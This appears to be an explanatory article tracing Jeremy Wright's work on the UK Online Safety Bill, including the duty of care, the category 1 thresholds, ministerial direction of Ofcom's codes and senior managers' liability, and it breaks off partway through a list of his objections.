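# Jeremy Wright and the Online Safety Bill, 2022–23

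## From White Paper to backbench: Wright's part in the Bill and his case for it

The Online Safety Act 2023 is the United Kingdom's main law on the safety of social media, search engines and other online services. It requires the companies that run them to reduce the risk of users coming across illegal content and of children coming across harmful content. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces it. The Act began as a government plan in 2019, came before Parliament as the Online Safety Bill in 2022 and became law in October 2023.

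Sir Jeremy Wright, the Conservative MP for Kenilworth and Southam, worked on the Online Safety Bill first as a minister and then as a backbencher, an MP with no government post. He was Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, from 2014 to 2018. He was then Culture Secretary from July 2018 to July 2019, and in that post he signed the White Paper, the government plan from which the Bill grew. By the time the Bill reached the Commons, he could only speak for it, question ministers and propose amendments, as any backbencher can.

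### The 2019 White Paper

Wright and Sajid Javid, then Home Secretary, launched the UK Government's *Online Harms White Paper* on 8 April 2019. The White Paper, a document setting out plans for legislation, proposed a statutory duty of care, which would legally require companies to take reasonable steps to keep their users safe. The duty would apply to any company that let people share or discover other users' material or interact with each other, including social networks, discussion forums, file-hosting sites and search engines. An independent regulator would write codes of practice, demand information and fine companies that broke the duty. A company could depart from a code if it convinced the regulator that its own method worked at least as well.

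Wright wanted a general duty instead of a list of rules so that the law would cover new kinds of harm. Wright (2019), in *Jeremy Wright speaking at the NSPCC conference 2019*, told the children's charity that the duty would sit above the codes, so no company could excuse itself by saying that the code had not mentioned a harm. He gave MPs much the same reason at the launch, according to the transcript in *Online Harms White Paper* (2019) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes Commons debates. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, wanted the law to treat platforms as publishers, responsible for the content on their sites. Wright thought the publisher-or-platform argument consumed a lot of time "and not necessarily to great purpose", and preferred to ask what a company could reasonably do to keep people safe.

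The draft Bill of May 2021 split the single duty into several narrower ones, and Wright came to accept that the original idea needed refinement. In a speech of 13 January 2022, in Parallel Parliament's *Jeremy Wright debates involving the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*, he described the difficulty of making clear to companies what the law requires while also keeping the law up to date with harms that nobody has foreseen. A joint committee of MPs and peers had suggested requiring systems that identify and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks. Wright found this "largely an elegant way to square that circle". He still worried that Parliament would have to legislate, which is slow, whenever it wanted to change the list of harms.

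### How the Bill worked

A service must first assess the risk of harms that could arise on it. It must then reduce those risks by means proportionate to the risk and to the provider's size and capacity. These obligations are called the safety duties. Ofcom publishes codes of practice with recommended measures, and the law treats a service that follows them as meeting the corresponding duty.

Every step after the first depends on the honesty and quality of the risk assessment, which companies write themselves. Wright complained in January 2022 that the draft Bill gave the regulator no way to deal with a hopelessly inadequate one. By December 2022 he could point to a power for Ofcom to make a service address a risk that its assessment should have identified, without waiting for the service to redo the assessment.

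Damian Collins, the minister in charge of the Bill for part of 2022, described it as a law about systems. For the most serious offences, a platform would have to show Ofcom that it could find the illegal material, was not recommending it, and was dealing with it, which might mean removing a post, limiting its spread or acting against the account behind it.

Nadine Dorries, then Culture Secretary, listed the penalties when she opened the second reading, the first Commons debate on the Bill (Parallel Parliament, *Online Safety Bill*, 2022). Ofcom could fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover, search its premises and, if necessary, have its site blocked in the UK. Senior managers who refused to co-operate with Ofcom could be prosecuted. When Labour's Alex Davies-Jones later said that such fines could be "a drop in the ocean" for the biggest companies, Wright disagreed and called the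 sums very substantial.

The duties on illegal content apply to services of every size. Further duties apply to Category 1 services, which are user-to-user services (where people can encounter what other users post) that meet threshold conditions set by ministers. Under the Bill as it stood in 2022, Category 1 services had to protect journalism and content of democratic importance, assess how their policies affected free expression and privacy, and state how they would treat certain legal material that might harm adults. The government expected only about 20 platforms to qualify.

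Wright's part in the Bill's passage ran as follows:

- 13 January 2022, debate on the joint committee's report on the draft Bill. Wright backed most of the report and asked for less ministerial discretion.
- 19 April 2022, second reading. The House of Commons agreed to the Bill under a time limit on backbench speeches. Parallel Parliament's list of Wright's contributions has no entry for that day.
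- 12 July 2022, first day of report stage, when any MP may propose amendments. Wright's dealt with children's well-being, the definition of journalism and ministers' power over Ofcom's codes.
- 5 December 2022, second day of report stage. He proposed changes to the category 1 tests. Ministers then sent parts of the Bill back to committee.
- 17 January 2023, last day of report stage. He argued about when the law should punish individual managers, and the Bill went on to the Lords.
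- 12 September 2023, Commons debate on the Lords' amendments. He supported the government's substitutes on harmful design and on category 1.
- 26 October 2023, Royal Assent. The Bill became an Act.

### The dispute over legal but harmful content

The fiercest argument was about a small part of the Bill, by Wright's count some eight to ten clauses out of about 190. These covered legal material that may harm the adults who see it. Dorries had published a provisional list of such material, which included abuse and harassment, intimate images shared without consent, the promotion of self-harm or eating disorders, legal suicide content, and demonstrably false health advice, such as telling people to drink bleach to cure cancer. A category 1 service would have had to say in its terms how it dealt with this material and apply those terms consistently.

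After July 2022 the Bill stalled while the Conservatives replaced their leader twice. On 26 October, the day after Rishi Sunak became Prime Minister, the former security minister Damian Hinds opened a debate on online harms in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Wright, who had only a few minutes, said that the only possible motives for more delay were the belief that the Bill could become perfect and the belief that its choices would get easier, and that both were wrong (transcript in Parallel Parliament, 2022).

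He then responded to the charge of censorship, arguing that platforms could already remove whatever they liked, so anyone anxious about free speech should worry more about the present than about the Bill. The Bill would oblige every platform to weigh freedom of speech alongside its duties to protect people. Platforms would have to describe how they would handle legal but harmful material, but would not have to delete any of it. Hinds had pointed out that, under a government amendment, a platform's stated policy could even be to do nothing. Wright conceded that a definition of "harmful" would be "helpful and necessary" if ministers were going to do more work on the text.

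Hinds also gave a reason for keeping the clauses that had nothing to do with protecting adults from themselves. Ofcom research had found that 32% of social media users aged 8 to 17 appeared on their accounts to be over 18, usually because they had given a false age when they joined. Rules that protected only users known to be children would therefore miss about a third of the children on social media. Labour's Richard Burgon made the case for protecting adults. His constituent Joe Nihill had taken his own life at 23 after seeing suicide content online. Burgon also cited figures for 151 people who died by suicide between 2011 and 2015 and were known to have visited websites that encouraged it or shared methods; 82% of them were over 25.

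The former cabinet minister David Davis, the Bill's best-known Conservative critic, called it a "censor's charter" in *David Davis MP writes on new laws to police the internet*. He was more careful in his Commons speech of July 2022, in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill*, where he feared that the Bill would curtail free speech by accident. He argued that companies facing enormous fines would delete content when in doubt. Campaigners would press them to tighten the policies they had to publish on lawful content, and the duty to apply those policies consistently would lead them to use automated scanning, which makes mistakes.

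Collins interrupted to say that neither Ofcom nor the government could insist on the removal of legal speech, and Davis did not deny it. The two sides largely agreed about what the clauses said but disagreed about what companies would do in response. Davis had good evidence in the government's own impact assessment, which expected content moderation to increase and treated whether the amount of legal but harmful content fell as a key question in judging the law. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that only requires companies to be open about their policies, and Wright's October speech did not address it.

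Davis's other evidence supports Wright's case at least as much as his own. A platform had once removed Davis for 24 hours after he gave speeches on vaccine passports, then restored him when it noticed the error. Davis told the story to show how clumsy automated moderation is, but the platform removed him when there was no Online Safety Act, using the unregulated private power that Wright had in mind. Dorries had promised that the Bill would give users in that position a right of appeal.

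The two men also drew different comparisons. Davis compared the online world with print, and endorsed a campaign by Index on Censorship, a free-speech organisation, which held that anything legal to say should be legal to type. Wright wanted the online world to resemble "every other world", and he noted that the state regulates many of those beyond the limits of the criminal law. Broadcasting is one example. Neither comparison settles much, since a social network publishes material as a newspaper does, but also hosts conversations and selects what people see.

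Joanna Cherry, a Scottish National Party MP and former prosecutor, gave the Bill a "cautious welcome" in July 2022. She too expected pressure groups to lobby platforms into suppressing their opponents' lawful speech. She said Twitter took down feminist opinions while leaving up images that threatened women with violence. Wright argued that platforms already had "almost unfettered control" and that the Bill at least gave them a framework for balancing competing interests. Cherry replied that this was why she welcomed it, but she kept her reservations. Unlike Davis, she proposed more legal control over moderation, by applying the Equality Act 2010, which forbids discrimination, to platforms' moderation decisions. She did not press the proposal to a vote.

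Wright had doubts about one of the Bill's free-speech safeguards, which required Category 1 services to take special account of journalistic content. The Bill did not define journalism, and its wording covered ordinary users' posts if they were "generated for the purposes of journalism". Almost anyone could claim that purpose, including people spreading harmful material. Wright's amendment 10 would have limited the protection to recognised news publishers. He admitted that this was too blunt, because some journalism outside those publishers plainly deserved protection, and invited the government to find something better.

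In late November 2022 the government conceded the critics' main point and announced that it would drop the clauses on legal material harmful to adults. Davis (2022) thanked ministers for the change on 5 December in *2022 Speech on the Online Safety Bill*. The duties to protect children stayed. Category 1 services would instead have to offer adults tools to reduce how much of this material they saw. Under a further duty, those services could remove lawful posts or ban users only where their own terms allowed it.

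The new arrangement answers Davis's fear of official pressure fairly well, because the choice passes from the company to the individual user. It does less for someone like Joe Nihill, because pro-suicide content stays visible until the user switches it off. Kirsty Blackman of the SNP objected to this in January 2023, in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill Debate*, arguing that people should have to opt in to pro-suicide or pro-anorexia content. She thought the Bill was by then only marginally better than nothing, which Wright called "a little grudging". He said it would make the internet significantly safer, though he did not believe the internet could be made safe.

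For the worst material, Davis instead wanted Parliament to pass a digital Bill every year and consider whether each harm was bad enough to be a crime. He largely got his way on self-harm, since the Act made it an offence to encourage or assist serious self-harm.

### Humility and workability

In his speeches, Wright repeatedly asked MPs and ministers to approach the Bill with humility, because no country offered a model to copy and parts of it would turn out to be wrong. He had told the Commons in 2019 that his own government should not claim "a monopoly on wisdom", and he used nearly the same words from the back benches in 2022. He also repeatedly asked whether companies could carry out each proposal, and said in July 2022 that a law that did not work would "keep not a single person any safer".

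Later that day he questioned how a proposal by Labour's Dame Diana Johnson would work. She wanted platforms to verify that everyone in a pornographic video was an adult and had willingly taken part. Wright thought it clearly desirable that a platform should know both things, but asked how it would find out, and whether it would question the maker of the video and accept the answer. He thought technology might help to establish someone's age, but that willingness was harder to establish.

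Jess Phillips, another Labour MP, replied that broadcasters already obtain signed consent forms from the people they show. Wright welcomed the point and said that if Johnson wanted platforms to rely on similar forms, her demand was manageable and perfectly reasonable. If she wanted stronger proof, he said, she would need to explain how a platform could get it. The difference matters because a producer who can coerce someone into performing can probably also coerce them into signing a form. Wright did not claim to have a solution and offered to discuss the question with Johnson another time.

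## Which platforms face the strictest duties

On 5 December 2022, the second day of report stage, Wright spoke about the rules that decide which companies go into category 1 and so carry the Bill's heaviest duties. The government was replacing the category 1 duties on legal but harmful content with a duty to offer adults tools for avoiding it.

Ministers strengthened the new duty while the Bill was in the Lords. Paul Scully, the minister then taking the Bill through the Commons, said in a September 2023 debate that category 1 services would now have to ask each registered adult whether they wanted the tools and assess how common the material was. The website Streetguide reproduces the debate.

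Schedule 11 of the Bill set out how a service qualified for category 1. The Secretary of State had to specify threshold conditions in regulations, and Ofcom had to apply them and keep a register of the services that met them. Ministers could choose the numbers, but they could not change the two kinds of condition a service had to meet. One concerned its number of users and the other its functionality, meaning what users can do there, such as forward a post or livestream. Because both were required, a small site could not qualify, however dangerous it was.

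Wright thought it was a mistake to reserve the strictest duties for the largest platforms. "Categorisation is about risk", he told the Commons, according to Hansard, and the riskiest platforms were not always the ones with the most users. Very harmful material might build up on a small site of its own accord, or move there because people who wanted to post it would look for lighter rules.

### The amendments of December 2022

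Wright's amendments 1 to 8 would have widened the kinds of fact that could count in deciding which platforms faced the strictest duties. They replaced "functionalities" in schedule 11 with "characteristics", defined to include a service's user base, business model, governance and other systems as well as its functionalities. The Bill already used this definition in its clause on risk profiles, which are Ofcom's descriptions of what makes different kinds of service dangerous.

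The change would have mattered most for small sites. A forum that encourages suicide and a gardening forum may offer their members the same functions, so a condition based on functionality cannot separate them, though one based on who uses the site or how it is run might.

Schedule 11 required a condition about users "and" a condition about functionality, and Wright's amendment 9 would have replaced that "and" with "or". Together with the other eight amendments, this would have allowed a service to qualify for category 1 on its size alone or on some other characteristic alone.

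Wright said that amendment 9 would allow Ofcom to designate small services, which slightly overstated its effect. Ministers would still have written the conditions, and Ofcom could have designated a small site only if a minister had first chosen a condition that small sites could meet. Amendment 35, which was on the same day's list but was not one of Wright's, would have given Ofcom the power to make the regulations. Whether ministers or Ofcom held that power seemed a minor question in 2022, but it decided the outcome in 2025.

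New clause 1 addressed delays in moving fast-growing platforms up from category 2B, a lower tier of user-to-user services with fewer extra duties. The Bill set no time limit for the move, and a company that did not want the additional work could dispute the decision and appeal to a tribunal. Under the new clause, which UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill, As Amended* (2022) gives in full, Ofcom could have made a service comply with the higher category's duties at once, provisionally, until it had finished a full assessment. Ofcom would first have had to consider that the service was likely to meet the conditions for that category, and that the duties needed to be applied urgently to avoid or reduce significant harm.

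Wright gave the example of a general election in which a platform that had recently gained a very large audience moderated political posts unfairly, taking down one side's and leaving the other's. A category 1 service must treat political opinions even-handedly, but this platform would still be disputing its status. Formal re-categorisation might take months with the vote only weeks away, and a fine afterwards would not undo any effect on the result.

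The example is good, but it also shows how strong the power would have been. Wright called it "injunction-style", but courts grant injunctions, whereas here Ofcom could have intervened on its own judgment in how a platform handled political speech during a campaign. The clause set no time limit and did not give the company a hearing. Wright expected Ofcom to use the power rarely. He also compared it with one the government had already accepted, under which Ofcom can make a service address a risk that the service's own risk assessment missed. The clause would not have helped with small sites, since it applied only to services that seemed likely to meet the thresholds anyway.

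### "Nearly"

Before the debate, the government had published its own draft amendments, which it planned to make when the Bill returned to committee. They would add "any other characteristics" to schedule 11. Wright said this "nearly" met his concerns. The government had accepted that facts other than size and functionality were relevant, but it had kept the "and", so to be in category 1, he said, "a service must still be big".

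Wright had support from other parties, including from Labour's Kim Leadbeater, who agreed with much of what he said and called the categorisation system "not fit for purpose". The Commons did not change the wording of schedule 11 that day, but sent it back to committee, as the motion in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate* (2022) records.

The committee reached it on 15 December. Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill (Third sitting)* (2022) shows how much of Wright's case the government took up:

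- On amendments 1 to 8 he got most of the substance. The government's own amendments let ministers take account of a service's user base, business model, governance and other systems, almost exactly his list. They added these as a further heading and left the functionality condition where it was.
- On amendment 9 he got nothing. The user-number condition stayed compulsory.
- In place of new clause 1 the government offered a watchlist of services approaching category 1. To be on it, a service needed at least 75% of the user numbers in one of the category 1 conditions, together with a relevant functionality or combination of features.

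Wright had already explained why a watchlist could not replace new clause 1. Ofcom would know which services to watch, but a dispute with a reluctant company would take just as long. When Labour's Alex Davies-Jones raised disinformation at elections, Scully repeated Wright's point that an election cannot be undone, but promised only to push Ofcom to work quickly. The Act has no provisional power of the kind Wright wanted. The general election of July 2024 came before ministers had set any thresholds, so no platform was in category 1 or close to a threshold, and even new clause 1 would not have helped.

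The same sitting also brought a more fundamental change, which attracted less notice. Schedule 11 had required ministers to consider harm to adults when they set the category 1 conditions. Scully said this no longer made sense once the duties about harmful legal content had gone. Ministers would instead have to consider how "easily, quickly and widely" users' posts spread on a service. Category 1 was now meant for the companies with the greatest influence over public discourse. Wright had argued that the government was measuring risk badly, and the government in effect replied that category 1 was no longer chiefly a measure of risk.

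Kirsty Blackman of the SNP tried to restore risk as a criterion with amendment 104, which would have placed in category 1 any user-to-user service that Ofcom assessed as posing a very high risk of harm, whatever its size. It went further than Wright's amendment 9, which permitted this result but did not require it, and which relied on a minister's assessment instead of Ofcom's. Blackman cited Kiwi Farms, a small forum whose users published the addresses of transgender people, some of whom had moved to another continent to escape the attacks that followed. She also argued that conspiracy theories often begin on obscure sites and spread, so a site with few users can still affect public debate.

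Damian Collins, by then a backbencher again, gave the best reply. He said that most of what Blackman described was already illegal, and that the duties on illegal content applied to every service. Category 1 would add a duty to enforce published terms, but extremist sites have few terms to enforce. The same argument applies to tools for hiding suicide content, which are not much use on a forum that contains little else. Later events support Collins to some extent. In April 2025, Ofcom opened its first investigation of an individual service under the Act, a suicide forum, and it could do so without the forum being in category 1.

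Blackman accepted part of this but still wanted such sites to give more information and offer the tools. Her case is stronger for sites where the worst material is lawful and mixed with other content. A switch to hide that material could help some users, and if sites had to measure it, the public would at least know how much there was.

Scully's own arguments were weaker. He said that extra duties would take small firms' staff away from dealing with crime and protecting children. That is a fair worry about ordinary small businesses, but a poor reason to spare a site that exists to cause harm. He also said that people who dislike small harmful sites can choose not to use them, but the people most at risk from a suicide forum are those who go looking for it. The committee rejected amendment 104 by eight votes to four.

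### From "and" to "or"

Baroness Morgan of Cotes (Nicky Morgan), who had succeeded Wright as Culture Secretary in 2019, took up his amendment in the House of Lords. The Lords agreed to it against the government's earlier position, and it came back to the Commons as Lords amendment 391. On 12 September 2023 Scully accepted it and thanked Morgan and Wright for campaigning on "small but risky platforms". The amendment let the Secretary of State set a threshold by user numbers, functionality, or both. Scully also adjusted the watchlist clause, because a service might in future qualify without meeting any condition about users.

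Wright told the Commons that he had proposed an identical amendment and congratulated Morgan on "doing a better job of persuading" the Lords than he had done with MPs. He said the change solved two problems, because small platforms with highly harmful material could now face stricter rules and large platforms that caused little concern, such as Wikipedia, could avoid rules they did not need.

Wright was correct about small platforms, but his account of Wikipedia is harder to follow. He said that big platforms were bound to be in category 1 under the old drafting, but that drafting required a functionality condition as well as a large audience. A minister could therefore always have excluded Wikipedia by choosing a functionality it lacked. Replacing "and" with "or" created more ways for a platform to fall into category 1 and gave ministers somewhat more freedom in writing the rules, but it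 did not protect any large service from those rules.

Other MPs were also concerned about small sites. Vicky Ford, a Conservative former children's minister, had heard from mental health specialists about a tiny forum that assigned young women dates on which to die. Two young people had killed themselves on their assigned dates before the specialists learned of it. Richard Burgon, whose constituent Joe Nihill had died after seeing suicide content, welcomed the amendment because some of the most dangerous material was on smaller platforms.

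Marcus Fysh, a Conservative concerned about innovation, wanted to limit the safety duties to larger platforms. Wright opposed this, pointing out that Fysh's amendment altered only the introductory clause, so the rest of the Bill would have contradicted it. More importantly, he argued, small platforms can hold very harmful content, and the Bill already required less of small companies because their duties had to be proportionate.

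The new wording met with general approval but required little. Scully spoke of the minister's "discretion" and still expected only the highest-risk services to be in category 1. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chaired the Commons culture committee and had once been responsible for the Bill, welcomed the flexibility and asked how it would work in practice.

### The 2025 regulations

A Labour government settled her question in practice in early 2025 with the threshold regulations, which followed Ofcom's advice. A service falls into category 1 if it has more than 34 million monthly active users in the UK, roughly half the population, and uses a content recommender system, meaning an algorithm that affects which users' posts other people see. The threshold drops to more than 7 million if the service also lets people forward or share other users' content on it.

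The table applies each version of the rules to two imaginary services. One is a suicide forum with 40,000 monthly UK users. The other is a social network with 10 million, which recommends posts and lets users share them.

| Rules | Suicide forum, 40,000 users | Social network, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bill | Out, unless ministers set the user threshold below 40,000 | In, if it meets both the user and the functionality conditions |
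| Wright's amendment 9 | Could be in, if ministers write a condition that does not depend on size | Could be in on size or functionality alone |
| The Act | Could be in, on the same basis | Could be in on size or functionality alone |
| 2025 regulations | Out: fewer than 7 million users | In, by the 7 million route |

The forum's position formally changed in 2023 and reverted in 2025. It would not even be on the watchlist, which starts at 5.25 million users on these figures.

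When a Commons committee debated the draft regulations on 4 February 2025, Wright, now an opposition MP, attacked them. He said that only 12 to 16 of some 100,000 services would be in category 1, and that ministers were using size as the only test even though Parliament had changed the Bill so that they did not have to. The minister replied that the Act made the spread of content the main consideration, so the regulations had to focus on services where posts spread easily, quickly and widely.

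The description "size only" is inaccurate, because even a service with 40 million users stays out of category 1 if it has no recommender system. Wright's underlying complaint still holds, since both routes into the category require a minimum number of users and no service with fewer than 7 million can qualify. The regulations combine a condition about users with a condition about functionality, as schedule 11 required before Morgan's amendment. His count of services is weaker evidence, because nearly all of the 100,000 are harmless and the previous government had expected only about 20 in category 1. The important question is whether the 12 to 16 services in the category are the right ones.

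The minister had the stronger legal argument. Schedule 11 requires ministers to take account of how easily, quickly and widely content spreads, in wording that Scully's committee inserted in December 2022. But it refers to spread "by means of the service", which excludes Blackman's example of a theory that starts on a small forum and then spreads on Facebook. The word "or" also gave ministers a choice, so they did not break the Act by basing the test on size and functionality together.

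But the Act did not force ministers to make that choice either. They must take into account how content spreads, but they may also consider any other characteristic or factor they think relevant. They could have written a condition for small services that combined a functionality with a feature of the user base or of how the site is run. Wright was right about why Parliament had changed the wording, since Scully had presented the amendment to MPs as an answer to small but risky platforms. If Wright made a mistake, it was earlier, when he and Morgan settled for a power that ministers could decline to use, whereas Blackman's amendment would have bound ministers.

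The regulations have not settled the other half of his 2023 argument either. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, challenged them in the High Court. Wikipedia has far more than 7 million UK users, so whether it falls into category 1 depends on how Ofcom interprets the words about recommending and sharing content. The foundation was particularly worried by a category 1 duty to let adults verify their identity and filter out users who have not. It argued that vandals could use such a filter to stop the anonymous volunteers who write and correct Wikipedia from repairing the damage.

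The court dismissed the claim in August 2025, but the judge warned that his decision did not leave ministers and Ofcom free to obstruct Wikipedia's work. He left open a further challenge if Ofcom put the site in category 1. Ofcom had planned to publish its register that summer but postponed it because of the case. A service takes on category 1 duties only once it is on the register, so the postponement delayed those duties too.

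## Who controls Ofcom, and who can be punished

### The minister's power over the codes

The Bill left the category 1 thresholds to ministers and also gave them power over the codes of practice. Ofcom writes the codes, but it must send each draft to the Secretary of State, who lays it before Parliament. Under clause 40 of the 2022 Bill, the Secretary of State could first order Ofcom to change the draft "for reasons of public policy". Because following a code counts as compliance, a minister who can order changes to the codes can largely decide what companies have to do.

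The draft Bill of 2021 was blunter and allowed a direction to make a code reflect "Government policy". *The role of the state*, by Carnegie UK, a foundation that helped Wright with his amendments, observed that the new phrase was more usual in legislation. It was unclear what difference the change made. Carnegie UK also said that ministers and Parliament interfere much less in Ofcom's regulation of broadcasting.

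Nadine Dorries promised a narrower power on 7 July 2022, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Ministers would use it only "in exceptional circumstances", and a list of reasons would replace "public policy". The list included national security, public safety, public health, international relations, economic policy and "burden to business".

Five days later, at report stage, Wright told the Commons that this was still too broad. His amendment 13 would have deleted the public policy ground from clause 40, and amendment 14 would have made the matching change to clause 41. Unlike some of the power's critics, he thought ministers should be able to act in a genuine emergency. But the statement did not say who would decide what was exceptional, which probably meant that the minister would. He found the last item on the list indefensible. In the speech, published on Parallel Parliament,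 he pointed out that the platforms are businesses and said that a burden on them could not be a reason to make an independent regulator rewrite its code. Almost every safety measure costs a company something, so a minister could have used that ground against nearly any part of a code.

Chris Philp, who had just left his post as minister for the Bill, defended the power. He said the government often has information from the intelligence agencies that Ofcom lacks, so it was "not wholly unreasonable" for ministers to propose changes in narrow fields. This is a good argument for a power covering national security, but it doesn't support one covering economic policy or burden to business, since Ofcom can ask companies about their costs.

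Amendment 13 left ministers able to direct changes to the codes on terrorism and child sexual abuse for reasons of national security or public safety. They could not direct changes to the other codes, even in the kind of emergency that Wright said he had in mind.

Another proposal on that day's list, which Streetguide reproduces, would have addressed Philp's point without giving ministers the final say. It would have let the minister write to Ofcom with evidence-based suggestions, at most twice for each code. Ofcom would have had to consider them and reply, and both sides would have published their letters with any sensitive passages removed.

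The government was slow to keep Dorries's promise. In June 2023, after the Lords committee stage, the Bill still contained a power to direct Ofcom on grounds of public policy, according to Carnegie UK (2023), which recommended deleting it.

The final wording is in section 44 of the Act. To direct a change to most codes, the minister must believe it is necessary for "exceptional reasons" relating to national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government. A minister may also direct a change to comply with an international obligation. Economic policy and burden to business are no longer grounds for a direction.

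The Act also bars ministers from using a direction to make Ofcom include a particular measure in a code. The minister must normally give reasons and publish the direction, but if publication would damage security or foreign relations, the minister need only announce that the direction exists and explain the secrecy. Under section 45 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Parliament must actively approve most codes that ministers have changed through a direction. However, if the terrorism and child abuse codes are changed on security or safety grounds, they stand unless Parliament objects.

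This is close to what Wright argued for, and in some respects wider than what he proposed, because it covers emergencies in every code. Wright had asked who decides what is exceptional. As he expected, the minister does, because the test is what the minister "believes". Ministers can also issue one direction after another. They are barred from requiring Ofcom to put particular measures into a code, but not clearly from requiring it to take them out, which is what a company lobbying against a code would want. A minister could no longer cite the company's costs, but if the company's home government took up its complaint, the minister might be able to cite "relations with the government" of that country instead.

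### Ministers, Ofcom and Parliament

Wright saw the dispute over codes as part of the larger problem of how to divide responsibility between ministers, the regulator and Parliament. He never specified the exact division, but he thought ministers should have emergency powers and Ofcom should have enough authority to be effective and independent. In July 2022, responding to amendments from Labour's Barbara Keeley, he also warned MPs not to keep for themselves powers that the regulator ought to have. He was glad that she had raised the subject, but thought her amendments had not found the right balance either.

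In September 2023 Wright still thought that Parliament "may not have got that exactly right yet". Sir William Cash, a veteran Conservative backbencher, had asked whether Ofcom should have to account for its online safety work in its annual report. Wright replied that Ofcom reported to Parliament anyway and would surely cover such a large part of its job, but he was less sure what MPs would do with the report.

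Several MPs wanted a permanent committee to oversee the Act. Paul Scully, the minister, instead offered the existing select committees, which could set up sub-committees, and a government review two to five years after the Act took effect. Damian Collins, who had set up such a sub-committee when he chaired the culture committee, had already objected that it had the same members as the main committee, who had many other things to do. Dorries herself had told a parliamentary committee that waiting two to five years for a review was "not good enough". She said nobody had heard of TikTok when work on the Bill began.

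Wright took up the idea of a committee in a debate he opened on 26 February 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025). The Act is framework legislation, in which Parliament sets the aims and powers and the regulator fills in much of the detail. Wright believed that Ofcom was using its powers too timidly, and he asked who could correct this. In his view, the government had just declined to do so when it accepted Ofcom's advice on the category 1 thresholds. He said that perhaps Parliament should not rely on ministers for this, because Ofcom's independence from them matters.

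He therefore wanted a joint committee of MPs and peers to scrutinise digital legislation as a whole. The Commons science and technology committee was already busy, and Parliament had been passing similar laws on digital markets, media and data. The regulators had set up a forum to co-ordinate their work, and he thought Parliament should do the same. He said debates were useful, but "shouting at Ofcom through the loudhailer of Westminster Hall" was less effective than a committee.

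This is somewhat at odds with his position in 2022. He complained in the same speech that the government seemed unwilling to press Ofcom to be more ambitious. Under the old public policy wording, a minister could have ordered Ofcom to broaden its code on protecting children. Under the narrower wording that Wright preferred, a minister would struggle to find grounds to do so. A committee is a reasonable compromise because it can question and embarrass Ofcom in public but cannot give it orders. However, this also means that Ofcom could ignore the committee's criticism.

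Feryal Clark, the minister who replied, agreed that scrutiny was important and promised to work with the existing committees in both Houses, but said that select committees were "a matter for the House". This is procedurally correct, and Collins had said much the same in 2023. It is also convenient for the government, because a new joint committee is unlikely without government support.

Two months later the online safety minister, Baroness Jones (2025), wrote to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee to explain how this would work. She listed the codes and regulations due before Parliament and offered to share draft regulations early "where possible", but warned that it would be hard to share them well in advance. This helps a committee keep up with the timetable but does not address its workload, which was Wright's complaint.

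### Who counts as a news publisher

Wright's amendments 10 to 12, also from July 2022, raised another question about who decides. With amendment 10, he tried to stop ordinary users from claiming the Bill's protection for journalism. Clause 16 required only that their posts have a journalistic purpose and a link to the UK, and he thought the second requirement excluded few people. Platforms would find it harder to take down harmful posts that met both requirements.

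His amendment would have kept the protection only for news publishers, so the definition of a news publisher had to be sound. The Bill named some organisations as news publishers. Others had to meet conditions in clause 50, which included having a standards code and a complaints procedure. The Bill set no standard for the quality of either, so a site could write a one-line code, ignore it and still meet the condition of having one. Amendments 11 and 12 would have required the code and the complaints procedure to be "suitable and sufficient".

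Wright immediately conceded that someone would then have to judge what was suitable and sufficient, but he did not say who. If platforms did it, the companies whose power over the press had worried MPs would be deciding which newspapers met the test. Many editors would like it even less if Ofcom, a state regulator, made that decision. Parliament was already using the same phrase for companies' risk assessments, which Ofcom can judge, but judging a newspaper's code of ethics is a different task.

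The definition became more important that same afternoon, when Collins, who had just become minister for the Bill, introduced a new clause. It would require category 1 services to notify a recognised news publisher and offer an appeal before removing its content, unless the material was illegal or exposed the platform to liability. In reply to concerns from Wright and others about bad actors, Collins promised to tighten the definition so that organisations under sanctions, such as the Russian broadcaster RT, could not benefit. Such organisations are easy to identify because the government keeps a list of them, but the promised change did not address unsanctioned publishers with worthless standards codes.

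### When managers can go to prison

Under the Bill as it stood in late 2022, managers could be prosecuted for information offences, for instance if their company failed to answer Ofcom's questions properly. Labour's Dame Margaret Hodge proposed making directors personally liable. In a debate on her amendment on 5 December 2022, Wright pointed out that if only information offences counted, a director who was "completely honest with Ofcom about their wrongdoing" would escape all personal liability. He agreed with much of what Hodge wanted, but thought her amendment had difficulties.

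Cash and another Conservative, Miriam Cates, then drafted new clause 2, which came before the Commons on 17 January 2023. It would have made senior managers criminally liable if their company broke its child safety duties with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. *Make Big Tech managers personally liable for child safety breaches online* (Cates, 2023) gives the maximum sentence as two years.

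Cates argued that the biggest companies could afford the fines. She also said that nobody could be held personally responsible at the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died after seeing self-harm and suicide content online. She thought only the threat of prosecution would make executives act before children came to harm. Cash said that British law already threatened managers with prison in many industries, including finance and construction, and he said "To hell with that" to those who claimed it could not be done online.

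The construction comparison is their best evidence. Cates wrote that accidents and deaths in the industry had fallen massively after managers became personally liable, though she did not show how much of the fall was due to the threat of prison. British health and safety law also makes prosecution easier by requiring the accused to prove that they could not reasonably have done more. Without a similar rule, technology executives would be harder to prosecute.

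Wright did not oppose prosecuting managers. His objections, in the debate on Parallel Parliament, were to the drafting:

- New clause 2 covered any breach of clause 11, however minor. That clause included duties to write clear and accessible terms of service, and he doubted that every failure to do so should be a crime.
- The main duties in clause 11 required "proportionate" measures, which meant weighing children's safety against privacy and free expression. A prosecutor would have to convince a criminal court that a manager had got that judgement deliberately or negligently wrong, and would also need evidence of what the manager knew and did.
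- He saw no reason to stop at children's safety, since some failures to deal with illegal content might deserve prosecution too.

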